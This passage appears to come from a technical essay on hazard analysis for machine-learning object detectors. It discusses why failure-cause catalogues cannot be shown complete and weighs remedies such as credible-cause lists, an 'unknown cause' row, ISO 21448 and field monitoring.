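Eyuboglu and colleagues prepared 1,235 test cases in which they knew which group the model did badly on. Domino identified the group accurately in 36 per cent of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Newer programs may do better, and a team that uses one will probably find some groups it would otherwise have missed. But if a search finds no such groups, that is only weak evidence that none exist.

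These programs also need labelled examples of the failures. If the test set contains no scooter riders, clustering cannot reveal that the detector misses them.

A team could still close its list of causes, but only by making them very broad, for example "data", "model", "hardware", "surroundings" and "anything else". Such a list is complete by definition, but it is no more help than "omission" in deciding what to test.

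### Listing only credible causes

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a practical answer in their templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe. The templates include the claim that the hazard analysis identifies "all credible causes". They chose "credible" because a list may be adequate without very unusual events that are possible in theory but unlikely in practice, though the team has to justify what it leaves out.

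They acknowledge that completeness is generally hard to demonstrate for this kind of analysis. The team should instead show that it has used all reasonable means, such as involving people with a broad range of expertise and running simulations. This standard is sensible because an assessor can check what a team did, even though nobody can check a list against unknown causes.

The reply requires a team to estimate a cause's likelihood before dismissing it as unlikely, but Bloomfield and colleagues themselves describe the likelihood of machine-learning failures as hard to quantify. They suggest assuming the worst case if necessary, but a team that does this for every doubtful cause will leave very little out.

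Rare causes can also add up. Suppose that each of 1,000 causes leads to one failure per billion kilometres. A team could reasonably call any one of them incredible. Together they lead to one failure per million kilometres, so a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a year would have 1,000 such failures a year. The team should therefore limit the combined failure rate of all the causes it leaves out, as well as the rate of each one.

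The credibility test also applies only to causes that someone has thought of. The hospital groups never listed omitted doses, so they never judged whether such omissions were likely.

### A row for unknown causes

A team can keep one row open for failures with unknown causes. Fault trees have a symbol for this, the "undeveloped event", which Pumfrey describes as a place marker for parts of the tree where there isn't enough information. On the detector's worksheet, this row would list "no box" as the failure mode and "not yet identified" as the cause.

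The row is useful only if it has a failure rate and a control. The Good–Turing estimate can provide the rate. If the detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and 1.2 per cent of those misses have an unlisted cause, the rate is 24 in 100,000 pedestrians. The control has to work whatever the cause is. Letting radar trigger the brakes on its own might qualify, as long as the unknown cause does not affect the radar too, but recording more night images would not.

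People may use the row for every failure they have no time to investigate. A team can guard against this by reviewing the row regularly and moving any cause it identifies to a row of its own.

ISO 21448 similarly allows for unknown hazards in whole vehicles. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, so one of the four resulting areas contains unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers have to reduce this area and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they do not have to prove that the area is empty.

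Evidence about unknown scenarios has to come from driving. If test cars cover 3 million kilometres without meeting a hazardous scenario that is missing from the list, the team can be 95 per cent confident that such scenarios occur less than once per million kilometres on average. This holds only for the roads, weather and software version tested.

### Adding entries from service

The remaining reply is that a catalogue does not have to be complete at first if people keep adding to it from experience. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on measures during operation, with sections on collecting field data, evaluating the risks found there, and retraining and re-approving the model. It also includes a periodic re-evaluation of the whole safety argument. Catalogues can grow in the same way, as the ML FMEA did when its developers added a step for ground truth.

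Adding failures to a catalogue as they occur works only if somebody notices and reports them. Shebl and colleagues compared a set of failures with the database, and the hospital groups had expected most of them to happen at least once a month. A single monthly failure would produce 36 incidents in three years, but the database contained only 22 relevant incidents of all types. Either the groups greatly overestimated the rates or staff reported few of the failures. Cars have a similar problem, because a detector that misses a pedestrian does not record the miss. Unless the driver brakes sharply or another sensor detects the pedestrian, nobody will know there is a failure to add to the catalogue.

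The team also learns about a new cause only after it has led to a failure. That may be acceptable if the failure is a near miss that radar caught, but not if it is a fatal accident. Monitoring therefore has to start where a failure does little harm, for example with a test driver on board or with the detector running while the car ignores its output. After adding a new entry, the team has to check all the cars on the road that run the same model.
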